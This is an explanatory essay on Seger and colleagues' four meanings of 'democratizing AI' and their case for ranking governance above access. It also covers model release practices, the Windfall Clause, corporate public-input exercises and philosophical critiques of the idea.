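# Seger et al. on the four meanings of "democratizing AI" and on open-sourcing models

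## What the 2023 paper was responding to

Technology companies, governments and researchers use "democratizing AI" to describe several different aims, including cheaper AI tools, the free release of AI models and public control over how companies build them. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) separated four meanings: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of the profits, and wider influence over the decisions that govern it. They argued that the first three are matters of access, which can do good or harm depending on the system, and that only the fourth gives the word "democratization" its moral force. On that view, making a product available to everyone is not in itself democratic.

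### Four companies and one verb

Microsoft began using the word "democratizing" early. Satya Nadella announced a "goal of democratizing AI" in his 2016 keynote at the company's Ignite conference. In *Democratizing AI*, a statement from the same period, Microsoft promised to take the technology "from the ivory towers and make it accessible for all." The plan had four parts: digital assistants such as Cortana, intelligence in every application, the same capabilities for outside programmers, and a supercomputer that anyone could reach through Microsoft's cloud. Programmers would use these capabilities over the internet, as Microsoft's customers.

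Meta used "democratize" in May 2022 to mean something closer to scientific exchange. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) presented a language model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The company published the code, a daily logbook of the training and a set of smaller models that anyone could download. The largest model went only to applicants from universities, government, civil society and industrial research laboratories, under a noncommercial license. Meta AI later described a gradual rollout in which it ranked requests, taking into account links to earlier publications. Successful applicants still needed hardware that most households could not obtain. Meta AI advertised that the model could run on "only" 16 of Nvidia's V100 chips, a modest number for a laboratory.

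The start-up Stability AI went further that same year with Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. It too released the model to researchers first. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the company stressed that the model ran on a consumer graphics card with under 10 gigabytes of memory, and it spoke of "democratizing image generation" for researchers and soon the public. A few weeks later, it announced in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that anyone could download the model for commercial or private use. The license made users responsible for using it ethically and legally, and the package included a filter for unwanted images that was on by default but that users could adjust.

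Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, has the mission to "democratize good machine learning". It explicitly defined this goal in June 2023, about three months after the paper's preprint, in *AI Policy @🤗*, a summary of its advice to a US government agency. The company said it wanted machine learning to be easier to develop and deploy, and easier for the people with a stake in it "to understand, interrogate, and critique." This last aim concerns scrutiny, which may interest people who never want to use the system themselves.

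So "democratizing" AI could mean renting a capability, applying for access to a model, downloading a model or inspecting one. A politician who endorsed the phrase would have been endorsing cloud services if they had heard it from Microsoft, or the irreversible public release of a model if they had heard it from Stability AI.

### What a company can release, and to whom

These efforts differ largely in which parts of a model are shared. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, September 2023), a much longer report led by Seger, sets out the vocabulary in the most detail. It also gives the fuller argument about open-sourcing. It argues that developers should withhold some highly capable future models from open release, at least at first, and seek the benefits of openness in other ways.

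A trained model has several separable components. The architecture is the code that defines its structure. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training code adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does its task well, and inference code runs the finished model. Someone who has the code but not the weights must repeat the training, which for the leading models of 2023 cost between $10 million and $100 million in computing alone, according to the report. Someone who has the architecture and the weights can easily write the inference code, run the model, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples to change what it does. The weights are also easy to transfer, since in 2023 they usually fit in a file smaller than 256 gigabytes.

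"Open source" comes from ordinary software, where it has had a fairly strict meaning since 1998. A license must meet ten criteria, which include free access to the source code and no discrimination between users or fields of use. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but its license fails that test because it bars companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model commercially and bars everyone from using its outputs to train other language models. Seger and colleagues define open-sourcing a model as making at least its architecture and weights freely available to the public. They left licenses out of the definition because their concern was risk, and a person who means to do serious harm will ignore the license, while the developer is unlikely to trace the breach. "Open-weight model" is a more exact name for a model whose weights can be downloaded, because it leaves open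 whether the developer has also released the training data and code.

Under the report's definition, Stable Diffusion was open-source, but the largest version of OPT-175B was not, because Meta AI chose who received it. The earlier paper used the term more loosely. Seger and colleagues wrote in one passage that Stability AI had open-sourced Stable Diffusion by letting people download and modify it under terms of use, but in another they reserved "full open-source sharing" for cases where every aspect of a system can be downloaded.

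The main alternative to releasing a model's weights is structured access, which Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, described as "controlled, arm's length interactions" between users and an AI system. The developer must restrict what people can do with the system and also prevent them from bypassing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane thought this worked best through the cloud, where the software stays on the developer's own machines. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic offered GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer can decide who gets access, filter requests, review the data customers submit for fine-tuning, and cut off customers who break the rules.

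*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reviewed five years of releases and arranged them in six levels, from fully closed to fully open.

| Level | What outsiders receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected outputs | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Successive versions over a planned period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through a website or chat window | Midjourney |
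| API | Requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model itself, with some components withheld | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, including the training data | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Staged release differs from the other entries in this list because it is a timetable rather than a kind of access. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied the effects with outside partners between releases. Seger and colleagues recommended the method as a cautious way to widen use, because the developer sees what people do with one version before deciding whether to release a more powerful one, and institutions get some time to adapt. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), called the concern about releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry" in retrospect,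 but credited it with leading the company to its present strategy of releasing systems step by step.

At each level of access, whether a hosted service, an API or a download, a developer can also choose to gate the model, restricting it to approved people, or leave it open to everyone. OPT-175B and Stable Diffusion both ended up as downloads, and differed mainly in that only OPT-175B was gated.

Restrictions on access can fail, however. According to Solaiman, Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered the model as a hosted service. Meta restricted the weights of LLaMA, a large language model, to approved researchers in February 2023, and they were circulating on the internet a week later. In a third case, described in the paper, Google researchers fearing misuse withheld the code for a technique that copies artistic styles, and a single programmer rebuilt it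 on top of Stable Diffusion within 11 days. Seger and colleagues concluded from such cases that a release policy should be judged by its likely effects, not its stated intent. This applies to restrictive policies as much as to open ones, and it limits how much safety a company can claim for a partly open release.

### Origin, authorship and method

The argument began as a blog post. Elizabeth Seger, who had completed a doctorate in the philosophy of science at Cambridge in 2022, was then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. In November 2023 she told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, a podcast on research into existential risk from AI, that "we actually wrote the blog post first and then wrote the paper." (GovAI's introduction to the post now presents it as a digest of the paper, which suggests a later edit.)

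The two versions differ in the third meaning. In *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*, Seger called it the democratization of "benefits" and thanked Divya Siddarth for suggesting the category. It covered benefits to communities that "build, control, and adopt" advanced AI. The paper narrowed this to profits, the value that accrues to organizations that build and control AI, and left out the adopters. Seger explained in the interview that "benefits" had been too broad. People benefit from AI both by using it and by helping to develop it, so the category overlapped with those of use and development. Filan gave an example of why the distinction matters. If everyone in the world paid GitHub $100 a year for Copilot, its programming assistant, and did useful work with it, the benefits would be spread very widely, but all the profits would go to GitHub.

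The preprint appeared in March 2023, and the final version followed in August in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society (pp. 715–722). According to a note on the preprint, Seger conceived most of the ideas and drafted most of the text, with feedback from Aviv Ovadya, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe; Ovadya conceptualized and drafted most of the part on methods for democratizing governance; and Siddarth conceptualized the section on profits and helped with editing. Ovadya was then at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and Siddarth was at the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI. Garfinkel was Seger's colleague at GovAI. Dafoe, one of the five authors, worked at Google DeepMind, the kind of company whose statements the paper examines.

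The paper is a conceptual analysis. Seger et al. gathered public statements, mostly from AI companies, sorted them by what the speaker seemed to want, and listed the goals and methods that go with each meaning. They did not conduct a survey or draw a systematic sample. They said they concentrated on companies because the leading laboratories have the most influence over how AI develops and who profits from it. Seger put the motive more bluntly when Filan remarked that most of the quotations seemed to come down to "everybody should use our product". The paper, she said, "was written initially as sort of a pushback" against that use of the term.

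A few clear examples of this sort are enough to show that people mean different things by the phrase, but not how common each meaning is. The authors rely on their own familiarity with the field when they write that the AI community mostly uses the term to mean wider use and development. The evidence is weakest for democratizing profits. One of the two people quoted in support is Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who, as the authors acknowledge, does not use the word "democratization". Seger also conceded to Filan that exact quotations from companies were hard to find. This weakens the paper as a record of usage, but does less damage to its point that sharing money and sharing decision-making are separate goals, which would be true whatever people called them.

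Seger also told Filan that the aim had been to describe how people use the term, "not necessarily saying how it should be used". But in the conclusion the authors recommend that speakers who only mean availability say "broad accessibility" instead, and they rank governance above the other three meanings. Examples of how companies use the term cannot settle either matter, so both claims need an argument about what makes democracy valuable.

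Companies are not the only ones to use the phrase. Seger (2024), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?*, a restatement for the Carnegie Council, kept "profits" as one of the meanings and added that governments and civil society often worry about how profits are distributed. She credited the governance meaning mainly to civil society groups such as the Collective Intelligence Project and the British think tank Demos, where, according to GovAI, she is now director of digital policy. Governments have since used the word in its older sense of access. The passage headed "Democratizing AI Resources" in the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, which 92 countries and international organizations endorsed, is about affordable access to the infrastructure and tools that countries need to build and adopt AI. Two months later Altman made "Democratization" the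 first of OpenAI's principles and used both senses in one sentence, saying that everyone should have access to AI and that democratic processes should settle the key decisions about it.

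## Use, development and profits: three meanings that amount to access

For each of use, development and profits, Seger and colleagues list people's goals and methods, and note where wider access could do harm.

### Wider use

Democratizing AI use means making it easier for many people to use AI systems. People already used the word this way in the early 2010s, when the "democratisation of 3D printers" meant that the public could more easily buy, build and operate them.

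The main goal of democratizing AI use is to spread the benefits, which include entertainment, better health and faster work. Some of these benefits could reduce inequality. Someone who lives far from a doctor, or cannot afford one, might get medical advice from an AI system, and someone with little schooling could have ChatGPT draft a formal complaint. But companies usually charge for their more powerful tools, which limits how far the benefits spread. Another goal is feedback, because developers can improve a product after seeing how people use and misuse it in more settings than they could test themselves.

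The most direct way to let more people use AI is to make the tools cheaper to buy and run. Developers can also design interfaces that require no technical training and help customers fit a model into their work. In some regions, people first need better internet access.

Seger and colleagues use drug discovery to show when wider use of an AI system doesn't make sense. Few people, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, would gain much from running a system that searches for new drugs. But a user could easily repurpose it to find toxins for chemical weapons, so opening it to everyone would add a serious risk for a small benefit. They suggest that a designated user could run the system under controlled conditions, while the resulting medicines go to anyone who needs them.

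This solution depends on the medicines reaching people. A company with sole access to such a system might charge more than many patients could pay, and the paper does not explain what would prevent this. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, raise the same difficulty about sharing benefits in general, because someone has to decide what counts as a social good, who distributes it and how. They also describe a danger of democratized 3D printing, which is that anyone with a printer and the right materials can make a plastic gun that might get through a metal detector.

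### Wider development

Democratizing AI development means helping a wider range of people contribute to designing and building AI systems. One goal is faster innovation. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in 2021 that technology companies could not imagine everything worth doing with AI, and that "hundreds of millions or billions of people" should be able to harness it. Seger and colleagues reply that faster progress is not always desirable, because more capable systems can do more damage and policy may not keep up.

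Another goal is to serve more kinds of people. A few companies with little diversity among their staff build products for the whole world, and these products work better for some groups than for others. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, argued that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. But people who can adapt a model to local needs can also adapt it to harmful uses, and developers struggle to enforce controls once they have released it openly. The remaining goal is outside evaluation, in which academics and smaller laboratories look for flaws that the developer missed. Seger et al. point out that this assumes having more people look will uncover more flaws.

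The paper describes five methods, and the most familiar is model sharing. Outsiders need some access to a model to study it, but greater access also gives malicious users more opportunity. Gated downloads and APIs can preserve some of the value of outside study with less risk.

The next method is to provide computing power, because a shared model is of little use to a group that cannot run it. Developers can offer cloud services, grant time on computer clusters, or release smaller models that need less of it. Limiting computing power can also stop malicious actors from building or modifying large models, so Seger and colleagues want developers to weigh the risks of providing it as carefully as those of releasing a model. Slow internet connections, scarce data storage and a lack of good data create similar barriers in poorer countries.

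The third method is project coordination, as with the language model BLOOM. Hugging Face coordinated the project, called BigScience, and the French government funded it. Over a year, more than 1,000 volunteer developers from around the world built a model that works in 46 languages. Unlike the outsiders who could study OPT-175B once it was finished, these volunteers took part in making the model, but they needed an organizer and public money to do so. They were already AI developers, so the project did little for people without technical skills.

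The last two methods are for those people. Governments and large companies can pay for education, especially for groups that are underrepresented among developers. Companies can also supply assistive tools. Microsoft, Google, H2O and Amazon have made no-code products that let people build models without programming, and Copilot helps less experienced programmers write software. Seger et al. mention a concern that people who rely on such assistants write less secure code and are too confident in it.

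Drawing on this range of methods, Seger told Filan that open-sourcing is one form of model sharing, which is one aspect of democratizing development, which is only one form of democratizing AI.

### Wider sharing of profits

Democratizing AI profits means spreading the money earned by organizations that build and control AI. The aims are to keep the gap between leading and lagging countries from widening, to reduce the harm from job losses, and to smooth the economic transition if the AI industry grows quickly. Voluntary schemes would also let companies show their commitment to the common good. Seger and colleagues also argue that sharing the profits is fair because generative AI draws economic value from training data that people produced over centuries, and sharing would acknowledge their work.

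Filan objected that the executives quoted in support of this category speak of "value" and "benefits", not profits. Scott, for example, said it would be a failure if most of the value AI creates went to a handful of companies on the US West Coast. Widespread gains for users, as in Filan's Copilot example, could satisfy Scott without any company giving up its profits. Seger conceded that some of the quotations "more vaguely gesture to just the value", and said that profit is hard to measure only as money arriving in a bank account. She added that policymakers discuss the subject more than companies do. In debates over universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, people had asked how to redistribute profits that shifted from workers to the developers of automation. This is the better part of her answer, because that dispute is about profits regardless of what the executives meant.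 But she agreed that few people who overheard the phrase "AI democratization" would think of sharing profits.

Philanthropy is the simplest way to share profits, but an unreliable one, and badly managed giving can make inequality worse. Governments could instead tax the profits and redistribute them, perhaps as a basic income. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports growing momentum for such taxes. US Senator Mark Kelly, for example, has proposed an AI Horizon Fund, which would use contributions from technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and environmental measures. The paper observes that the people AI harms, such as workers it replaces and residents near data centers who pay higher utility bills, usually do not share in the profits.

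Creators have a more specific claim, since companies train models on their work. A company can pay artists, musicians and programmers to license their work for a training dataset. But a model may keep earning money long after it is trained, and Seger and colleagues left open whether creators should receive further payments. They suggested that more general redistribution might be the answer.

### The Windfall Clause in figures

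Under the Windfall Clause, a company would promise, before it had a serious prospect of extremely large profits, to give away part of any it later earned. This is a middle course between charity and taxation, since joining would be voluntary but the promise would be binding. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) set out the proposal in *The Windfall Clause*. Two of the six authors, Garfinkel and Dafoe, also worked on the democratization paper.

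As Seger and colleagues summarize it, the obligation begins when a company's annual profits exceed a substantial fraction of world output, such as 1%. The money would go to a "Distributor", which would look for the projects that do the most for human welfare. The Distributor could make grants to charities, invest in infrastructure or pass money to governments.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* projects world output of about $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates, so the 1% trigger would be about $1.26 trillion. Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Four quarters of profit at that rate would total $261 billion, about a fifth of the trigger.

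Anthropic, which builds some of the leading models, is much further from the trigger. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reported an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion for the first half of the year. At that rate Anthropic would earn about $3.2 billion a year, and the trigger is roughly 390 times that. So the largest profits of the AI boom are going to a chip supplier, which may not count as an organization that builds and controls advanced AI.

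The 2019 proposal had a lower starting point than the 1% trigger suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues drew up a schedule that works like income tax bands. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. Applied to 2026, the schedule gives these results:

| Annual profits | Share of world output | Amount owed |
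|---|---|---|
| $3.2 billion (Anthropic's rate) | 0.003% | Nothing |
| $261 billion (Nvidia's rate) | 0.2% | $1.3 billion |
| $1.26 trillion (the 1% trigger) | 1% | $11 billion |
| $2 trillion (hypothetical) | 1.6% | $159 billion |

Nvidia would therefore already owe about half a percent of its profits if it had signed. Small early payments were part of the design, meant to show that signatories intended to keep their promise and to test whether the arrangement worked before large sums were at stake.

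A company might sign because the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it succeeded, it would owe about $488 billion a year. After allowing for the long delay and the 99% chance of owing nothing, they put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, only 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) likewise assumes that firms give up little expected revenue by joining. Persuading firms to sign gets harder as a windfall becomes more likely, because the expected cost rises.

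O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxation might be better overall. They argued for the clause because it requires the agreement of individual companies rather than political majorities, and because it could send money across borders, which most taxes do not. They also worried that companies would escape their obligations through loopholes or creative accounting. Anthropic's accounts show how much the definition of profit matters. In the half-year for which it reported the adjusted income of $1.62 billion, it lost $80 billion under standard accounting rules, mostly because of a non-cash change in the value of convertible notes. If the clause used the IMF's figure for world output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, the trigger would rise to about $2.2 trillion.

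It is also unclear who should control the money. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted distributors to be effective, accountable, legitimate in the public's eyes and acceptable to the companies that would have to sign, but they left the design to later work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, has since been researching a Windfall Trust, a fund in which everyone on earth would be entitled to a share, so people would not depend on a distributor's choice of projects.

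### Where the categories overlap

Filan pointed out that use overlaps with development, because a person who uses a tool for a task is also developing a way to use it. The paper counts no-code tools that let people build models for their own needs as development, but in the interview Seger counted customization, including fine-tuning a model for a particular need, as use. A shopkeeper who fine-tunes a model on the shop's records could belong in either category. Development also overlaps with profits. Seger noted that if more people could build AI products, competition might prevent the large laboratories from becoming a natural monopoly.

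Filan then asked whether promoting one kind of democratization would also promote the others. "Kind of, maybe, sort of, not really," Seger replied. She agreed that wide use can help people govern a technology, because an informed public is better able to decide how to regulate it. After the release of ChatGPT, for example, even her parents were texting her questions about AI.

But one kind does not guarantee another. Wide use can leave all the profits with one company, and a company could give away its profits while letting nobody else work on its models. So the categories can still help someone ask which goal a company is pursuing, even though the boundaries between them are unclear. The unclear boundaries would cause more trouble in law, because a regulator who wanted to allow wide use but restrict development would have to decide whether fine-tuning counts as use or development, and the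 paper offers no test for this.

### Lin on access and unequal power

The drug-discovery example concerns deliberate misuse of an AI system. Ting-an Lin, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, was also concerned with systems that harm people when everyone uses them as intended. In *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Lin (2024) examined whether democratizing AI use, development or governance would reduce algorithmic injustice, but left out profits. Lin defines algorithmic injustice, which can arise without anyone intending it, as a situation in which a society shaped by AI systematically places undeserved burdens on large groups of people and gives others unearned benefits.

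Lin accepts that wider use can help. Health workers in India, which has far too few eye doctors, have used a system developed by Google to screen people with diabetes for an eye disease that can blind them. But wider use can also spread a system's faults. Many American hospitals used an algorithm that directed fewer medical resources to Black patients, and each additional hospital that adopted it would have extended the harm. Restricting access to trusted users, as in the drug-discovery example, would not have solved this problem, because hospitals were the intended users. The hospital example shows that a biased system can do harm at scale, but not that wider access usually makes inequality worse.

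Lin also distinguishes formal from substantive access. People have formal access to a tool when they can afford it and are allowed to use it, and substantive access when they are also able to use it. Making a chatbot free gives people formal access, but someone with poor digital skills may still need teaching before they can use it.

On development, Lin doubts that lowering technical barriers changes much by itself. If thousands of new developers build on the same few models and datasets, their products may all repeat the same errors and reject the same people. More development also uses more energy, and the environmental damage tends to fall on already disadvantaged groups. Lin sees more promise in participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help decide what to build and whose interests it should serve. But companies often lack the time or resources to do this well, and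 they may consult people without giving them any power over the decision. Lin's example of a better approach is Common Voice, a Mozilla project that invited the public to contribute and check voice recordings. The resulting open dataset covers more than 100 languages, including some for which few recordings existed, so participants changed the material that other developers build on.

Lin uses "democracy washing" to mean applying the label "democratizing AI" so broadly that it discourages scrutiny of what a company is doing. Seger had made a similar complaint to Filan the year before, saying companies had "democracy-washed their products". They differ on the remedy. Lin would let people keep the word "democratizing", rather than switch to "broad accessibility", as long as they specify which kind they mean, because use, development and governance all affect who holds power. Yet Lin is also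 one of the six people who wrote the essay by Acosta-Navas and colleagues, which is stricter and ties "democratizing AI" to collective governance.

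## Governance: why the authors rank it first

Democratizing AI governance means giving the people affected by AI influence over how it is used, developed, shared and regulated. Governing AI involves weighing risks against benefits to decide whether anyone should build or release a system and who may use it. People can influence these decisions through referendums, public hearings, citizens' assemblies and other means. Seger and colleagues aim for legitimacy, which means that people accept the process behind a decision as fair and well considered, even if they disagree with the result.

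People who use a free chatbot have no say in how the company builds it. *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI* (Zimmermann, 2026) likewise argues that access to generative AI does not give us control over it.

### What wider influence could achieve

One goal is to stop a single company from making dangerous decisions alone. Competition gives AI developers a reason to hurry. Seger and colleagues compare them with BP before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which they attribute largely to a series of cost-cutting decisions. The comparison supports outside checks on companies, but not necessarily new democratic ones, since an elected government's regulator was already supervising BP's drilling and failed to prevent the spill. Seger and colleagues also quote Mostaque's warning against letting "a centralised, unelected entity" control the world's most powerful technology. But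 Mostaque was defending Stability AI's release of its models, and did not address who should decide on such releases.

Another goal is fairness. AI systems have treated some groups worse than others in hiring, facial recognition, lending and predictions of who will commit another crime. Some misuse, such as voice-cloning scams, also harms some groups more than others. If the people at risk help make the decisions, developers are less likely to overlook these harms or the groups that could benefit.

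The remaining goal is to settle questions that reasonable people disagree about, such as how much risk is acceptable, what counts as "fair" and which values an AI system should follow. Public discussion may uncover agreement. It may also show that a question has no single answer and that each community should decide the details for itself.

### Four ways to involve the public

The paper describes four methods, which differ in who takes part and why others should accept the result.

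| Method | Example | Claim to legitimacy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing democratic institutions | A new regulator modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration | Voters can hold the government to account | Political deadlock, and no authority abroad |
| Multistakeholder bodies | Partnership on AI | Companies, academics, media and civil society all take part | Agreements may not be binding, and the public did not choose the members |
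| Open participation | An online consultation | Anyone interested can contribute | Volunteers may not resemble the public |
| Representative deliberation | A citizens' assembly | Members mirror the population and hear from experts | Organizers choose the question and may ignore the answer |

Seger and colleagues favor representative deliberation, in which a stratified lottery selects the members. The lottery avoids the self-selection that comes with volunteers, and organizers can draw members from several countries, or from the whole world, when a decision affects more than one country. Companies and campaigners can give evidence, but the members decide the recommendations. Meta ran national and transnational pilots and then a nearly global process. Twitter had planned pilots before its sale in 2022.

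The paper mentions no drawback to this method, so the weakness in the table is this report's addition. A company that convenes an assembly can choose a question whose answer won't affect its business plans. Another drawback is that people may more readily accept representatives they elected, even if representatives chosen by lottery resemble them more closely (Wielinga and Buijsman 2024, *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*).

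### Public input at AI companies

In 2023 Anthropic tried a lighter form of representative input with the Collective Intelligence Project, which Siddarth runs with Saffron Huang. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", written principles that a model uses to criticize and revise its own answers. The organizers recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to mirror the population, who proposed 1,127 principles online and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The organizers then turned the proposals with broad support into a constitution, which shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic had written.

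Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories, including age and disability. Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from the exercise and added it to Claude 3's constitution.

The exercise shows that public input can change a model's behavior without making it less capable. But the participants voted on short statements and did not question experts or deliberate together. They all lived in the United States, although people in many countries use Claude. Anthropic also decided for itself what to do with the results.

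OpenAI began in 2023, when its Democratic Inputs program funded 10 outside teams to design ways for the public to participate in generative AI. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the results and interviewed some of the teams. They found that the projects shared several rarely stated assumptions, and they encouraged other forms of participation, perhaps organized outside the technology industry. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behavior it wants, and, like Anthropic, decided for itself which changes to make.

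These exercises fall short of Altman's 2026 principle that democratic processes should settle the key decisions about AI, because a company that asks for advice remains free to reject it. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) call Anthropic's exercise and Meta's forums initial steps. They propose a scale of "Democracy Levels", with milestones for judging how far an organization has moved toward democratic decision-making. They think democratic processes are most valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole.

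### The ranking argument

The argument for placing governance above use, development and profits has four steps:

1. Wider access to AI, or to the profits from it, can help people or harm them.
2. Whether wider access is good therefore depends on the interests and values of the people it affects.
3. Democratic processes reveal those interests and values.
4. So if a democratic process chooses to restrict access, that decision takes precedence over the aim of widening it.

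Seger and colleagues compare such a decision with existing restrictions on certain medicines, nuclear weapons and hazardous laboratories. They infer that the word "democratization" gets its moral and political value from governance. A company that says it is democratizing AI implies that a democratic process would have chosen wider access, though the company has usually not consulted anyone. They therefore call "AI democratisation" a mostly unfortunate term and prefer "broad accessibility" when that is all a speaker means.

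Researchers use the word loosely too. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined how papers on language processing and machine learning use it. Of those that wrote about democratization, 75% did not state its goal and 59% did not say what would bring it about. The stated goals were mainly wider access and use, especially for people without expertise. "Broad accessibility" would describe those goals well and make what Lin calls "democracy washing" harder.

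The drug-discovery example establishes the first step. The second step is less clear because people's interests can differ from their preferences. For example, someone may want an AI companion even though it makes them lonelier. The paper refers variously to "interests and values", "will and preferences" and "acceptance and desire", and a vote or an assembly may not serve all of these equally well.

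The argument depends most on its third step. A majority may misjudge its own interests or ignore those of a minority. The process may also win acceptance without improving the decision. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm did not make people think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. People may have valued having a say, or they may have found the original division hard to improve. Either way, a company could gain legitimacy in Seger et al.'s sense by holding a consultation that changes very little.

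### Equality and the rights of minorities

Filan doubted that "democratization" gets its appeal from collective decision-making. He said that the word often suggests equality, and that a society can have equality without collective decision-making, or the reverse. A donor who builds free libraries makes access to books more equal without holding a vote, and a majority can vote to take away a minority's rights. If Filan is right, a company that uses "democratizing" to mean equal access is not relying on the appeal of elections. The authors could still say that equal access to something dangerous is bad, but they would need another reason to rank governance first.

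In reply, Seger stood by the claim that access is neither good nor bad in itself, but was less sure about the rest. She said many methods can serve people's interests, and that deciding how to sell water bottles doesn't require a global panel. The case for a democratic process is stronger when a decision has large effects or might harm some groups especially badly. When Filan asked whether democratizing AI governance was inherently good, she said, "I don't think so." She added that a full democratic process is probably not a net benefit if its burdens far outweigh its value.

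This softens the paper's claim considerably. The paper says the value of wider use, development and profits depends on the interests and values of the people affected, and Seger now applies much the same test to governance. This leaves the narrower claim that when a decision is important and people disagree about it, those affected should have more say than the company that stands to profit.

Wielinga and Buijsman offer a firmer basis for that claim, starting from equality. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that some people dominate others when they can set the conditions in which the others act, and the others have no similar control over them. A social media company that chooses what millions of people see has this power over them, even if everyone can use the service for free. On this view, people should have a say because it makes them equal to those who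 build the system, whether or not their advice improves it. Equality then becomes a reason for democratic governance, so Filan's two sources of appeal no longer conflict.

Wielinga and Buijsman also take the danger to minorities seriously. An elected government could order a policing system that reinforces stereotypes about a group whose views it never considered. They therefore want oppressed groups to have guaranteed representation, and decision-makers to give those groups' views real weight. The 2023 paper lists constitutional protections for minorities among its democratic processes, but its argument for ranking governance first doesn't use them. That argument would be stronger if its final step gave precedence only to decisions that respect such protections.

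### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, published a broader attack on the idea in January 2022, more than a year before the paper by Seger and colleagues, which cites it. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022), he opposed the call for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He made five objections:

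1. The call rests on weak grounds, because AI does not create a need for democratic legitimacy.
2. Wider participation would be redundant, because it would overlap with existing forms of governance.
3. It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustice.
4. It is morally shortsighted, and would create oversights and moral problems of its own.
5. It is the wrong response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that motivate it.

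The first objection rests on Himmelreich's view that people are owed a democratic say when something coerces them, affects their lives pervasively or organizes cooperation across society. AI does none of these things by itself, though the institutions that use it may. In Filan's example, someone worried about facial recognition should focus on whether the police are democratically accountable rather than on the software. The objection about resources is that the people whom AI systems treat worst often have the least time, money and freedom to organize, so most of those who take part in an open process may be other people.

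Seger agreed with much of this. She accepted that participation is expensive, and that the public may be poorly placed to judge technical questions such as how to test whether a system is dangerous. It makes more sense to ask people how much risk they would accept or which values a system should follow. But she said that how the police should use AI is already a question of AI governance, so making the police more accountable would help democratize AI governance.

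Her answer removes part of the disagreement, but it makes the idea less distinctive. If "governance is just decision-making", as she told Filan, an ordinary law passed by a parliament can count as democratizing AI governance. Himmelreich would have little reason to object to that. He wanted to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, rather than to broaden participation. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* likewise recommends indirect democratic oversight, because direct participation could be slow, costly and very burdensome for citizens. The ranking argument's comparisons with medicines and nuclear weapons also fit this approach, since governments, legislatures and treaties, rather than citizens' assemblies, imposed most of the restrictions on them.

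The remaining dispute is whether existing institutions are good enough. Wielinga and Buijsman argue that in some cases they are not. Social media and search engines could not affect so much of people's lives without their algorithms, so it makes little sense to treat the algorithms as incidental. In Dutch municipalities, civil servants have often introduced algorithms at their own discretion, without a policy decision by elected politicians. Zimmermann gives a German example in *How to really democratize AI*. Several states use police software from the American company Palantir under names that conceal its origin, such as HessenData in Hesse and VeRA in Bavaria. Zimmermann wants the public to have a say before governments sign such contracts.

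The Dutch and German cases show that electing a government does not guarantee public control over the AI its officials use. The remedy may not have to be an assembly, since the better-run administration Himmelreich argues for might also help. His approach is less useful against a foreign company whose product shapes public life in a country that cannot easily regulate it.

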